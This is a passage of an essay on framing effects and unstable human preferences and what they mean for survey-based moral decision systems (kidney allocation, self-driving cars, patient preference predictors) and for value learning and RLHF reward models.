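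Zhou and colleagues' experiments provide some indirect evidence, because people chose the gamble about as often when its average outcome was 20% better or worse. If most people had been exactly indifferent, that change should have determined what nearly all of them chose. People with incomplete preferences could ignore the change if the range of outcomes they couldn't rank were wide enough. But people who compare only categories such as "some saved" and "none saved" could ignore it too, so the experiments can't establish that preferences are incomplete.

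This defense could excuse almost any inconsistency. Without other evidence about a person's values, a researcher who finds two conflicting answers can always say that the person had no ranking. McKenzie and colleagues also distinguish incomplete values from a limited ability to work out what one's values imply. In the second case there is a best option, and a person who switches has failed to choose it at least once. Experiments rarely show which is the case, partly because participants usually have only a few minutes to think.

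Incomplete preferences also explain why switching may be permissible, but not why so many people switch in the same direction. They don't fully protect people from costly combinations like the double choice about money, either. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people limit this danger by sticking to an arbitrary first choice in later, related decisions. Many of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study did something somewhat similar, carrying their first answer over to a second case with the opposite frame.

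### What a choice of words can reveal

The argument's other premise, that the two descriptions give the same relevant information, can be false even when the descriptions are logically equivalent. A speaker's choice of words may reveal something beyond their literal content, which McKenzie and colleagues call information leakage. For example, a doctor might be more likely to mention a treatment's survival rate if it is higher than other treatments' rates. A patient who hears "85% survive" can then reasonably infer that the treatment is better than average, and would miss this if they treated the phrase exactly like "15% die".

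Sher and McKenzie (2006) tested this idea by asking participants to pour half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then put either the "half-empty" or the "half-full" cup at the edge of the table. Both cups now held the same amount, but participants chose the cup that had been full more often when they were asked for the half-empty one. Speakers also choose words that fit the context. When people had to describe a research team with 30 successes and 20 failures, they mentioned the successes more often if the team was impressive in other respects.

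These inferences can also produce a framing effect. In an experiment by Leong and colleagues (2017), people rated a basketball player as more valuable when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when he "missed 60% of shots". A second group read one of these descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" gave lower estimates, which made this player look better by comparison. A third group read both percentages and an estimate from someone in the second group. They rated the player as more valuable when the estimate came from someone who had read "made", although they had all read the same description.

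In another experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect, presumably because they already knew how well players shoot. The wording of a medical problem affected them as much as it affected everyone else. This is good evidence that they were using the wording as information and weren't just more careful readers.

Kahneman and Tversky compare framing effects to visual illusions, and McKenzie and colleagues accept the comparison but argue that both may reflect useful abilities. We see two identical tabletops in a drawing as different shapes because we interpret the drawing using depth cues that help us in the real world. One man who regained his sight after about 40 years of blindness was immune to this illusion, but he also had trouble interpreting real scenes. A person who never responded to a speaker's choice of words might have similar trouble understanding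 what the speaker meant.

All this supports leakage as an explanation of attribute framing, in which the wording describes a single thing, but the case is much weaker for risky choices. The disease problem describes both programs in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. Leakage could explain the result only if a speaker's decision to talk about lives saved implied something that favors the sure option over the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established such a pattern, so their stronger defense of people who switch is that these people's preferences may be incomplete.

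Other critics question whether the two versions mean the same thing. The linguist Bart Geurts points out that someone can be glad that 200 people will be saved without being glad that 400 will die. But the person may just be glad about one part of the outcome and not the other, which does not make the programs different. The programs would differ on the lower-bound reading, where "200" means "at least 200", although Fisher (2020) argues in *Rationalising Framing Effects* that this reading can justify people's choices only if the numbers do mean "at least" in that context.

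### Conflicting values

Preferences can also be incomplete because a person has two values and no rule for settling conflicts between them. McKenzie and colleagues take an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student was torn between leaving France to fight the Nazis and staying home to support his mother. Each choice served one of his values better, and weighing the values more precisely might not have helped.

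The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that when two values conflict, looking at the problem through different frames can be part of thinking rationally about it. A person who uses only one frame may overlook something important. If the values still conflict after the person has considered both frames, their choice may depend on which frame they are using, without any failure of reasoning. In the disease problem, the two values could be making sure that some people survive and keeping open the chance that everyone does.

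It is less clear that the wording brings out these values. In both frames, readers can see that one program has a certain outcome and that the other might save everybody. Bermúdez applies his theory to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but not to simple risky-choice framing effects. If a person's two values are equally legitimate, a survey that uses only one frame favors one of them. A government would then be wrong to treat the result as the person's considered view, though the person may have made no mistake.

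Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, suggests that framing may not change people's intuitions at all. Experiments in which small details, such as a dirty desk or a hot drink, seemed to transform moral judgments have mostly failed to replicate, but framing effects have replicated. Many social psychologists had seen both as evidence that judgments are easily changed. Knobe concludes that people's judgments are generally not easy to change, so framing effects need a different explanation.

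Knobe reports having three intuitions about the disease problem at once: that the sure option is right in the gain frame, that the gamble is right in the loss frame, and that the right answer can't differ between the two. These can't all be true, but each could be stable, as in other philosophical puzzles. The third intuition could also explain why people who have answered one frame often carry their answer over to the next.

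This account fits the experience of many people, including Kahneman and Tversky's puzzled respondents, but it needs more evidence as a general account because people also change many of their answers when the wording stays the same, as they did with repeated lotteries and sacrificial dilemmas. A fair test would give people both frames of the disease problem several times and see whether each frame keeps producing the same answer. Even if it did, stable but contradictory intuitions would not settle which program to choose.

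### Letting expected value decide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that we should not leave such decisions to intuition. His 2008 essay "Circular Altruism" compares saving 400 people for certain with a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. He writes that most people choose the sure option, but that most prefer the gamble when the same choice is described as 100 certain deaths or a 10% chance of 500 deaths. The gamble saves 450 people on average, so Yudkowsky recommends it in both versions. He thinks the lives at stake matter far more than our comfort with the choice.

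Choosing the option that saves the most people on average gives the same answer in every frame, and over many independent decisions it will almost certainly save more people. If the sure option saves 400 people and the gamble saves 450 on average, then over ten such decisions the sure option saves 4,000 and the gamble saves 4,500 on average. Kahneman and Tversky saw some appeal in this rule when lives are at stake, and named it as one of only two ways to guarantee invariance. They rejected it for money, because an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has many.

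Yudkowsky holds that lives are different because saving one person is worth just as much however many others survive. This is a moral view that does not follow from expected utility theory, which allows people to be cautious about lives. Someone who cared especially about preventing the worst outcome, for example because the 500 people were all that remained of a community, could consistently take the sure option in both frames. Yudkowsky can say that this person is wrong, but he would then be correcting their values rather than discovering them.

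His rule also gives no answer to the original disease problem, in which both programs save the same number of people on average.

The other way to guarantee invariance is to translate every description of a problem into one standard form before deciding. Business students learn to do this by thinking about their total wealth instead of separate gains and losses. For health policy, Kahneman and Tversky ask whether the standard form should count deaths from the disease in question, from all diseases or from any cause. The choice could change the answer for anyone whose attitude to risk depends on the total, but not for people who care only about the average number of deaths.

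### What people say about their own inconsistency

Kahneman and Tversky defended description invariance partly by reporting that their respondents wanted to obey it. Kahneman later proposed letting people judge whether the differences between two versions of a problem justify different choices. This would spare experts from deciding what counts as equivalent, but researchers would have to find out what people think. Kahneman and Tversky had given only informal reports of this.

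In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects* (Frisch, 1989), 31 students answered both versions of nine problems on a computer, with the two versions of a problem never back to back. They then saw each pair together and said whether people should treat the two situations in the same way. In the disease problem, 65% of students (about 20) had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% (about three) said that the versions called for different treatment. At least 17 of the 20 therefore apparently accepted that they should have been consistent.

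The students did not simply agree with whatever economists recommend. Economists advise people to ignore money they can't get back, but most students said they would play tennis with a painful elbow more often if they had paid $300 to join a club, and most defended this difference when they saw the two versions together. Fewer students defended different answers to the disease problem than to any other problem that produced a framing effect.

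Frisch's later results gave less support to Kahneman and Tversky. According to McKenzie and colleagues, in two experiments published in 1993, Frisch asked people who had switched in the disease problem whether the versions should be treated alike. In the first experiment 69% said yes, but only 47% did in the second. Fisher cites the same article as evidence that people typically regard the frames as equivalent. Both descriptions could be fair, because people who never switched may be more likely than those who did to see the frames as equivalent.

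In three experiments not yet published in full, McKenzie and colleagues gave people arguments for and against consistency. In the first, participants considered a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence them. Reading an argument for either side, or for both, made no significant difference.

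In the second experiment, 45% of participants gave different ratings to ground beef labeled "85% lean" and "15% fat". When they saw the labels side by side, only 15% changed a rating, usually to make the two match. Participants also rated how reasonable such differences were, on a scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had rated the beef differently gave an average of 6.4, and the others gave 3.3. After reading arguments for both sides, only 2% changed their beef ratings, and people on average found the inconsistency slightly more reasonable than before.

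The third experiment used a version of the disease problem. In the gain frame, 71% of participants chose the sure option, compared with 55% in the loss frame. About 20% switched between the frames, so roughly 18% must have switched in the usual direction and 2% in the other. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to answer the two frames differently, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable). The average rating was 1.3 among those who had switched and 0.1 among the others.

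Participants then read two arguments, one that only outcomes and probabilities matter, and one that a person can reasonably look at the problem from more than one perspective. Their ratings hardly changed. The analysis included only the 53% who correctly answered a fairly difficult question about the arguments, so a failure to follow them does not explain this result. But excluding nearly half the participants also makes the results a poor guide to what people in general think.

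These figures cast doubt on the claim that people who show framing effects generally wish they didn't, but they don't show that people are content to be inconsistent. An average of 1.3 out of 3 is a mild endorsement, and people who have just given two different answers have a motive to defend them. A person might also find different answers reasonable and still prefer to be consistent. The wording of the arguments probably matters too, as McKenzie and colleagues warn.

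Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) paid people to say which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule the person had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and offered a chance to revise. Many people had endorsed the standard rules and changed their choices to fit them.

The order of the tasks may explain much of the difference. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed a general rule before they had any answers to defend, whereas McKenzie and colleagues' participants read an argument for each side after they had answered. Nielsen and Rehbeck's rules also concerned choices between lotteries for money, so we can't assume that people would accept description invariance as readily when lives are at stake.

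Researchers could combine the two methods by asking people whether they accept description invariance before showing them both versions of the disease problem. They could then ask those who accept the principle but violate it which answer they want to keep. If most kept the same program whichever frame came first, that would be good evidence that they had a preference despite the framing effect. If most kept their first answer, that would suggest they had formed the preference while answering.

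## Decision systems built on surveys of moral choices

Some researchers want software to follow people's moral views when it helps decide which patient receives a kidney, how a self-driving car should act in an unavoidable crash, or which treatment an unconscious patient would have chosen. They usually ask people to judge hypothetical cases and then fit a formula to the answers. Most of these surveys question each person only once, on the assumption that their answers would be much the same a week later. When researchers tested this assumption with cases about kidney patients, many people changed their answers to the harder cases.

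### From choices to weights

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm selects the swaps. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Borg and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had one kidney to give to one of two fictional patients. Each respondent judged all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles, which differed in three features, including alcohol consumption and skin cancer. Comparing pairs is now a popular way to collect moral preferences for AI systems, according to *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025).

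Researchers often analyze such answers with the Bradley-Terry model, a choice model that gives each patient a priority score. The score is the sum of the patient's features, each multiplied by a weight. The model links the scores to choices as follows:

ln(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B) = score of A − score of B

Suppose the weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependent child. If Patient A would gain 10 more years than Patient B, but B has one more dependent child, A's score is higher by (10 × 0.1) − 0.5 = 0.5. The model predicts a 62% chance that a respondent chooses A. Fitting the model means finding the weights whose predictions best match the choices people made.

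Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's choices into one set of scores, built the scores into the algorithm and tested it in a simulated exchange. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that such an algorithm will always favor the higher-scoring profile, although respondents sometimes preferred the other one. In the example above, a 62% chance in the survey would become a fixed rule. The remaining 38% could come from a minority who firmly prefer Patient B or from people who waver between the two, and one answer per person isn't enough to tell which.

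### Asking about the same patients again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies that questioned the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 questions. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time. The researchers analyzed the answers of people who had completed at least half the questions, 19 in one study and 52 in the other.

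On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer (the one they chose most often) at least 99% of the time. According to the study's abstract, they departed from it 10 to 18% of the time on controversial pairs, although the averages for individual pairs run from about 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

These percentages understate how often two answers conflict. Someone who chooses A eight times and B twice departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but 16 of the 45 pairs of their answers conflict, or 36%. Two answers to the same controversial question in the second study conflicted an estimated 20% of the time, based on the averages and spread that Boerstler and colleagues report. In the repeated sacrificial dilemmas, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, though people could also give a neutral answer.

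Many of the changes in people's answers were probably close decisions, since people were less stable when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Mistaken clicks and haste don't explain the changes. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. For one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others.

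Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients could choose differently on different occasions while following a stable rule. The choice would still matter to the patients, though. Researchers also can't simply leave out close calls, because those answers are the most useful for working out where a person's preference shifts from one patient to the other.

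Boerstler and colleagues accept that asking once may be enough when people have clear preferences, or when 80 to 90% stability will do, but not for policies about who gets a kidney. Pooling many people's answers would smooth out random changes, but the researchers doubt that this solves the problem. In their example, 52.9% of all answers favored a patient with an elderly dependent and a longer wait over one who would gain more years of life. But with only 52 respondents, such a narrow majority would be uncertain even if nobody changed an answer. A much larger survey could establish what the majority prefers, but not what a person who wavers prefers.

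*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with more people. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart. Each had 60 comparisons of patients described by eight features, such as dependent children, years of life gained, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session.

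On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient. The 20% figure is more substantial than it looks, because even someone who flipped a coin every time would depart from their usual answer only about 36% of the time, since the researchers identify the usual answer afterward from those same flips. The 404 people who kept coming back were probably also more conscientious than the many who dropped out.

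Keswani and colleagues also found that people's answers were less stable when the two options scored nearly the same under their own fitted weights. Part of this link may be an artifact, because erratic answers shrink the fitted weights and so make every comparison look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size, and still found a correlation of 0.43 on controversial pairs.

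### Changed answers and changed rules

A person can change an answer without changing the rule behind it, so Keswani and colleagues measured the two kinds of change separately. They fitted separate weights to the person's 60 answers from each session. They then used the weights from different sessions to predict which patient the person would choose in each of 10,000 random pairs, and measured how often the predictions agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

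The researchers divided participants into four groups by splitting both measures at the median, so about half the participants count as unstable on each measure by definition.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Fitted rule | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a simple rule and relied more and more on one feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with a more complex rule and simplified it |
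| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed their weights considerably |

These descriptions may make people's rules sound more definite than they were. A rule fitted to 60 answers is an estimate, and it can change even when the person's actual rule does not. Boerstler and colleagues checked for this by simulating people who always applied the same fixed list of priorities. In their second study, models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on 89% of all possible pairs. The figure was 80% for real people and 73% for models of two different people.

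Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change their rules. But the simulated people never answered at random, and a real person with fixed weights who sometimes did would also fall below 89%. Random answers also tend to spread the fitted weights across all the features, so some of the people who seemed to use many features may just have answered erratically.

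Instability also made people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model they trained on pooled answers, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be wrong whenever someone departed from it.

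The best evidence that some people's rules changed is that predictions became less accurate over time. For people who were unstable on both measures, prediction errors rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Purely random answers would be as hard to predict the next day as a week later. However, errors could also have risen because people became more careless with each session.

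### Earlier or later answers

If a person's answers change, a system could follow the earlier ones, the later ones, an average or none of them. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on why the answers changed. People who relied on fewer features in later sessions may have been tired, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence of what they value. But if they had worked out what mattered most to them, their later answers are better evidence.

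Someone who at first considers both criminal records and years of life gained, and later considers only years of life, may have decided that a patient's past is irrelevant or may have stopped reading the whole description. The choices look the same either way. A designer therefore has to assume an explanation before picking a technical method, because some existing methods give recent choices more weight and others treat part of the data as errors.

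Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. This should help, but their data suggest that the reasons need checking too. The people with the most stable answers relied on few features but tended to report that more features than that had mattered.

It is also unclear how to test whether a designer has chosen well. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) collected kidney decisions over two weeks and found that models of individuals predicted choices better than models built around stable preferences. But predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether the designer chose well, because a model that reproduces a person's tired answers scores as well as one that reproduces their considered answers.

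### Self-driving cars and the missing option

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that showed people two possible outcomes of an unavoidable car accident and asked which the car should choose. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published an analysis of about 40 million decisions by more than two million people. They estimated how much each of nine features affected people's choices and found, for example, that people favored saving the young over the old and people of high status over those of low status.

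Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that respondents could not say that such features should not count. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group had to choose whom the car should save, while the other could also choose to have it treat both sides equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but in the second, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

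These answers are consistent, since someone can want cars to ignore gender and still prefer to save one gender if ignoring it is impossible. But a designer who saw only the first result might build a car that favored women, which hardly anyone wanted.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording made equality more attractive. The other options mentioned killing, while the equality option offered, for example, to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally. It could just as accurately have been described as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In a second study, with 843 people, Bigman and Gray had used a less flattering description, in which the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower on half the questions. But 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, so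 the more attractive wording can't explain that majority.

Awad and colleagues also had data from sliders, which users could set after making their choices and whose midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, equality was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, although the choices on the site had favored people of high status. For age, users still leaned toward saving the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment. A designer would therefore find conflicting results on age in the two surveys, even though both let people choose equal treatment.

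The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which could have kept the final settings close to those choices. Awad and colleagues anticipate this objection and note that more than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but users could move a slider and still leave it near its starting position. The researchers leave open whether the two methods measure the same stable preferences in different ways or measure different parts of preferences that are inconsistent and not yet settled.

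### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

When patients can't decide for themselves, a relative or another surrogate often has to choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgment. In studies with hypothetical cases, surrogates wrongly predict the patient's choice about a third of the time.

Patient preference predictors are statistical models meant to estimate what treatment an incapacitated patient would most likely want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to build them from large surveys that link people's treatment wishes to characteristics such as age, education and religion.

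*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning, built with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on health and aging. The models predicted whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners. How useful this is depends partly on how many participants wanted resuscitation, because if 65% did, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

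In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and interviews, so that its predictions would reflect the patient's own values instead of those of similar people. By April 2026 they had not completed a prototype.

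Critics question whether a patient's wishes are definite enough to predict. *What the patient would have decided* (2006) argues that substituted judgment, as commonly stated, is indeterminate and gives surrogates little or no guidance. Framing effects could cause this indeterminacy. McNeil's lung cancer experiment suggests that some people would accept surgery after hearing survival figures but refuse it after hearing mortality figures. If an unconscious patient is one of these people, there is no single answer to what they would have decided.

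Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply to critics who say patients' stated preferences are unreliable. They argue that a predictor only has to compare well with the alternatives, and that the same objection, taken to an extreme, would also invalidate advance directives. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* similarly argues that patients' changes of mind limit human surrogates as much as software. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the 2026 paper, also worked on both repeated kidney studies and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

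This reply is a good reason not to demand more of software than of relatives, but it doesn't show that the patient had a wish for either to find. A relative who thinks the patient had no settled view can say so and consider what would be best for the patient, while a program that always produces an answer could hide the fact that the patient had no settled view.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a related concern about the personalized version. If a patient's records contain their views on the decision, the family would do better to read them directly. If not, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people while sounding like the patient. Marchegiani proposes software that finds and quotes relevant statements with their date and context. This approach may underestimate what a model could infer from many weak clues, but if a patient had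 said different things at different times, the family would at least see the conflict.

Earp and colleagues, who defend such systems, have also clarified that they want to predict which treatment best fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. For example, a morbid fear of needles should not rule out intravenous drugs. This helps when a person's values clearly favor one treatment, but not when they leave both options open.

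Unstable preferences also make the predictor harder to test. Earp and colleagues propose asking people who can still make their own decisions what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios, then comparing their answers with the predictor's output. Those answers may reflect the fears and passing moods that the predictor is supposed to leave out. Asking the same people on several occasions, with different wordings, would show which wishes were stable enough to predict.

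One experiment that Earp and colleagues cite does account for instability in people's answers. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people and had language models use the interviews to answer survey questions on their behalf. The models matched people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues at one point treat this as 85% accuracy, which would be much higher than that of most surrogates. But if people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the models would have matched only 68%, which is about how often surrogates are right on medical questions. Marchegiani adds that these models were given each person's interview, which makes the task easier than learning a person's views from years of scattered records.

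Language models can also be sensitive to framing, so a doctor might get a different prediction by rewording the question. Earp and colleagues accept this and call for systematic testing, but note that people have the same weakness. They see the predictor as an optional aid that would leave the decision with people. It could be valuable to patients without a surrogate and to relatives who feel that the whole decision rests on them. They also see an advantage over advance directives, which may be many years old, because a predictor could use data from the patient's last weeks or months. That assumes the later view is the better guide, which is doubtful if illness or fear has temporarily changed what the patient says.

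Other researchers have suggested having software predict a patient's choices and fill in a draft advance directive, which the patient could correct while still able to. But in Halpern's trials, pre-ticked boxes changed many patients' choices about end-of-life care, so people might leave a wrong prediction in place simply because it was already on the form.

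## What a learning system infers from unstable answers

Value learning means using human choices or judgments to infer what an artificial system should aim at. Kidney allocation software does this on a small scale, and chatbot companies do it with large collections of human ratings. The usual formula gives every option a single value, even if people's answers depend on the wording. In that case, the value may not match what people chose under any wording.

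### From percentages to values

The Bradley-Terry model from the kidney studies is a logistic choice model, in which the difference in value between two options equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. Developers of language models also use it to train reward models, which are programs that score responses. As *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) explains, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to predict which one people preferred.

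In 1981, 72% of students chose the sure option in the gain frame, so its value exceeded the gamble's by ln(0.72/0.28) = +0.94. In the loss frame, 22% chose it, so the difference was ln(0.22/0.78) = −1.27. The sure option is clearly better by the first figure and clearly worse by the second.

Neither group was close to evenly split, but a system that ignored the frame would pool their answers, making people look nearly indifferent. With equal numbers from each frame, 47% of people chose the sure option, and the difference in value is −0.12. A health department relying on this result might let cost decide between the programs.

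The pooled figure also depends on how often each frame appears in the data, so the way someone writes the questionnaire can change the public's apparent preference. If 90% of the answers came from the gain frame, 67% would favor the sure option and the difference would be +0.71, but if 90% came from the loss frame, the difference would be −0.99.

Collecting more answers in the same mix of frames does not correct the estimate. With about 300 students, the estimate of −0.12 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.22 in either direction. A million answers would reduce that margin to 0.004 but leave the estimate at −0.12.

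Random noise does less harm than a systematic shift. Suppose a fifth of the people in the gain frame answered by flipping a coin. The share choosing the sure option would fall from 72% to about 68%, and the difference in value from +0.94 to +0.74. The sure option would still rank higher, and with enough data we could be confident of that. A systematic shift pushes many people in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out and can reverse the ranking. The logistic model allows for people who sometimes pick the option they value less, but it has no term for the wording.

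### Why behavior does not separate preferences from mistakes

We could add such a term, so that the difference in value plus a shift for the frame determines each answer. The table shows three ways to do this, with positive numbers favoring the sure option.

| Assumption | Difference in value | Shift in the gain frame | Shift in the loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the loss frame distorts choices | +0.94 | 0 | −2.2 |
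| Both frames distort them equally | −0.16 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| Only the gain frame distorts them | −1.27 | +2.2 | 0 |

All three versions predict that 72% choose the sure option in the gain frame and 22% in the loss frame, so more answers to these two questions could not distinguish between them. Even a difference of +3 would fit the data if both frames made people more likely to choose the gamble.

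Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this result. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Any pattern of actions is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner produces those actions whatever the person wants. More observation doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

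When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Three of the simplest explanations are that the person wants exactly what they do, that they want nothing and act by rote, and that they want the opposite of what they do and always choose the worst action. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart that is about as simple, in which every want is reversed and the planner works against the reversed wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that a sensible explanation is longer than the three absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is.

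Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, and two opposite aims could explain why. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

We could learn more by watching Alice when she already knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that we would still rely on what they call normative assumptions about how people think, for example that Alice is not trying to fail at what she wants. People share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about what someone else wants. The theorem is therefore compatible with correct guesses about other people's aims, but it means that a system can't get all of its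 assumptions from behavior.

Description invariance is a normative assumption of this kind. It rules out the interpretation that students wanted the sure option when they read about survivors and the gamble when they read about deaths. But we can't use it to choose between the rows of the table without a further assumption, for example that both frames distort choices equally. Nothing in the students' answers supports that convenient assumption. If people's preferences are incomplete, or if people construct them while answering, every row may be wrong.

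### Modeling a known bias

Psychologists know a lot about human biases, so a system doesn't have to consider every conceivable planner. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and tested how well a system could infer what those people wanted. They used simulations because nobody can check an inference about a real person against that person's true reward function.

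A bias could make preferences easier to infer. In one simulation, a driver approached slower traffic. A driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed, so watching them removed less than 1% of the system's uncertainty about their preferences. A driver who planned only a few steps ahead merged if speed mattered little to them, but tried to overtake if it mattered a lot. Watching this driver removed about half of the uncertainty.

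Chan and colleagues also tested biases in 20 small random environments. Almost every bias, at some strength, made preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality did, provided the system modeled the bias correctly. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, which is the closest of their biases to the disease problem. However, they did not vary the reference point, so they did not test framing.

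Framing could similarly reveal how strongly people prefer one option. Suppose we knew that the gain frame adds 1.1 to the sure option's lead in value, that the loss frame subtracts 1.1, and that people otherwise choose the option they value more. Someone who switched with the frame must then value the two options within 1.1 of each other, and someone who chose the sure option in both frames must prefer it by more than 1.1. If framing didn't affect someone, their choices would show only which option they preferred, not how strongly. But we would have to learn the size of each shift from another source, because many different pairs of shifts could produce the same answers.

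Chan and colleagues found that a system that treated a biased person's errors as random noise could do worse than one that ignored the person's behavior and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because they can't see a larger one farther away. A system that allows only for noise infers that the larger reward is not worth much more to them. In many cases, a system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

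Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the model of human behavior can cause a very large error in the inferred values, if the model is wrong about exactly the actions the system happens to observe. But they also proved that, under an assumption they consider reasonable, the average squared error in the inferred values grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Roughly, they assume that if making a goal more valuable has made some action less likely, raising the goal's value further won't make that action more likely again.

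The second result is less reassuring for framing, because a model that ignores the wording is far off. It predicts that 47% choose the sure option in both frames, when the actual shares are 72% and 22%. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify a single true reward function if the model of behavior were correct. They set aside whether this is true, which is the main difficulty for the disease problem.

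A system can also be mistaken about which options a person thought they had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages and buys the flashy one, so a robot infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In extreme cases, a robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants. The lower-bound reading would cause this error in the disease problem, because people who take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 are not choosing between the two programs that the system has recorded. A clearer description would then fix the error, whereas correcting for bias would remove a sensible preference for saving more people.

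### Feedback used to train language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to score well with a reward model, which is trained on human annotators' judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of these judgments do not express preferences at all. They searched two public datasets for cases where an annotator had judged the same or similar material more than once.

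One annotator in the PRISM dataset rated a chatbot's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% of these exchanges, like the greeting, gave people no real basis for a preference. In another 32%, people could reasonably judge the response in more than one way. For example, when a chatbot stayed neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model, one annotator rated the same answer 87 and 54, perhaps finding it balanced one time and evasive the other. Because the cases were selected for their inconsistency, these percentages do not show how common inconsistency is.

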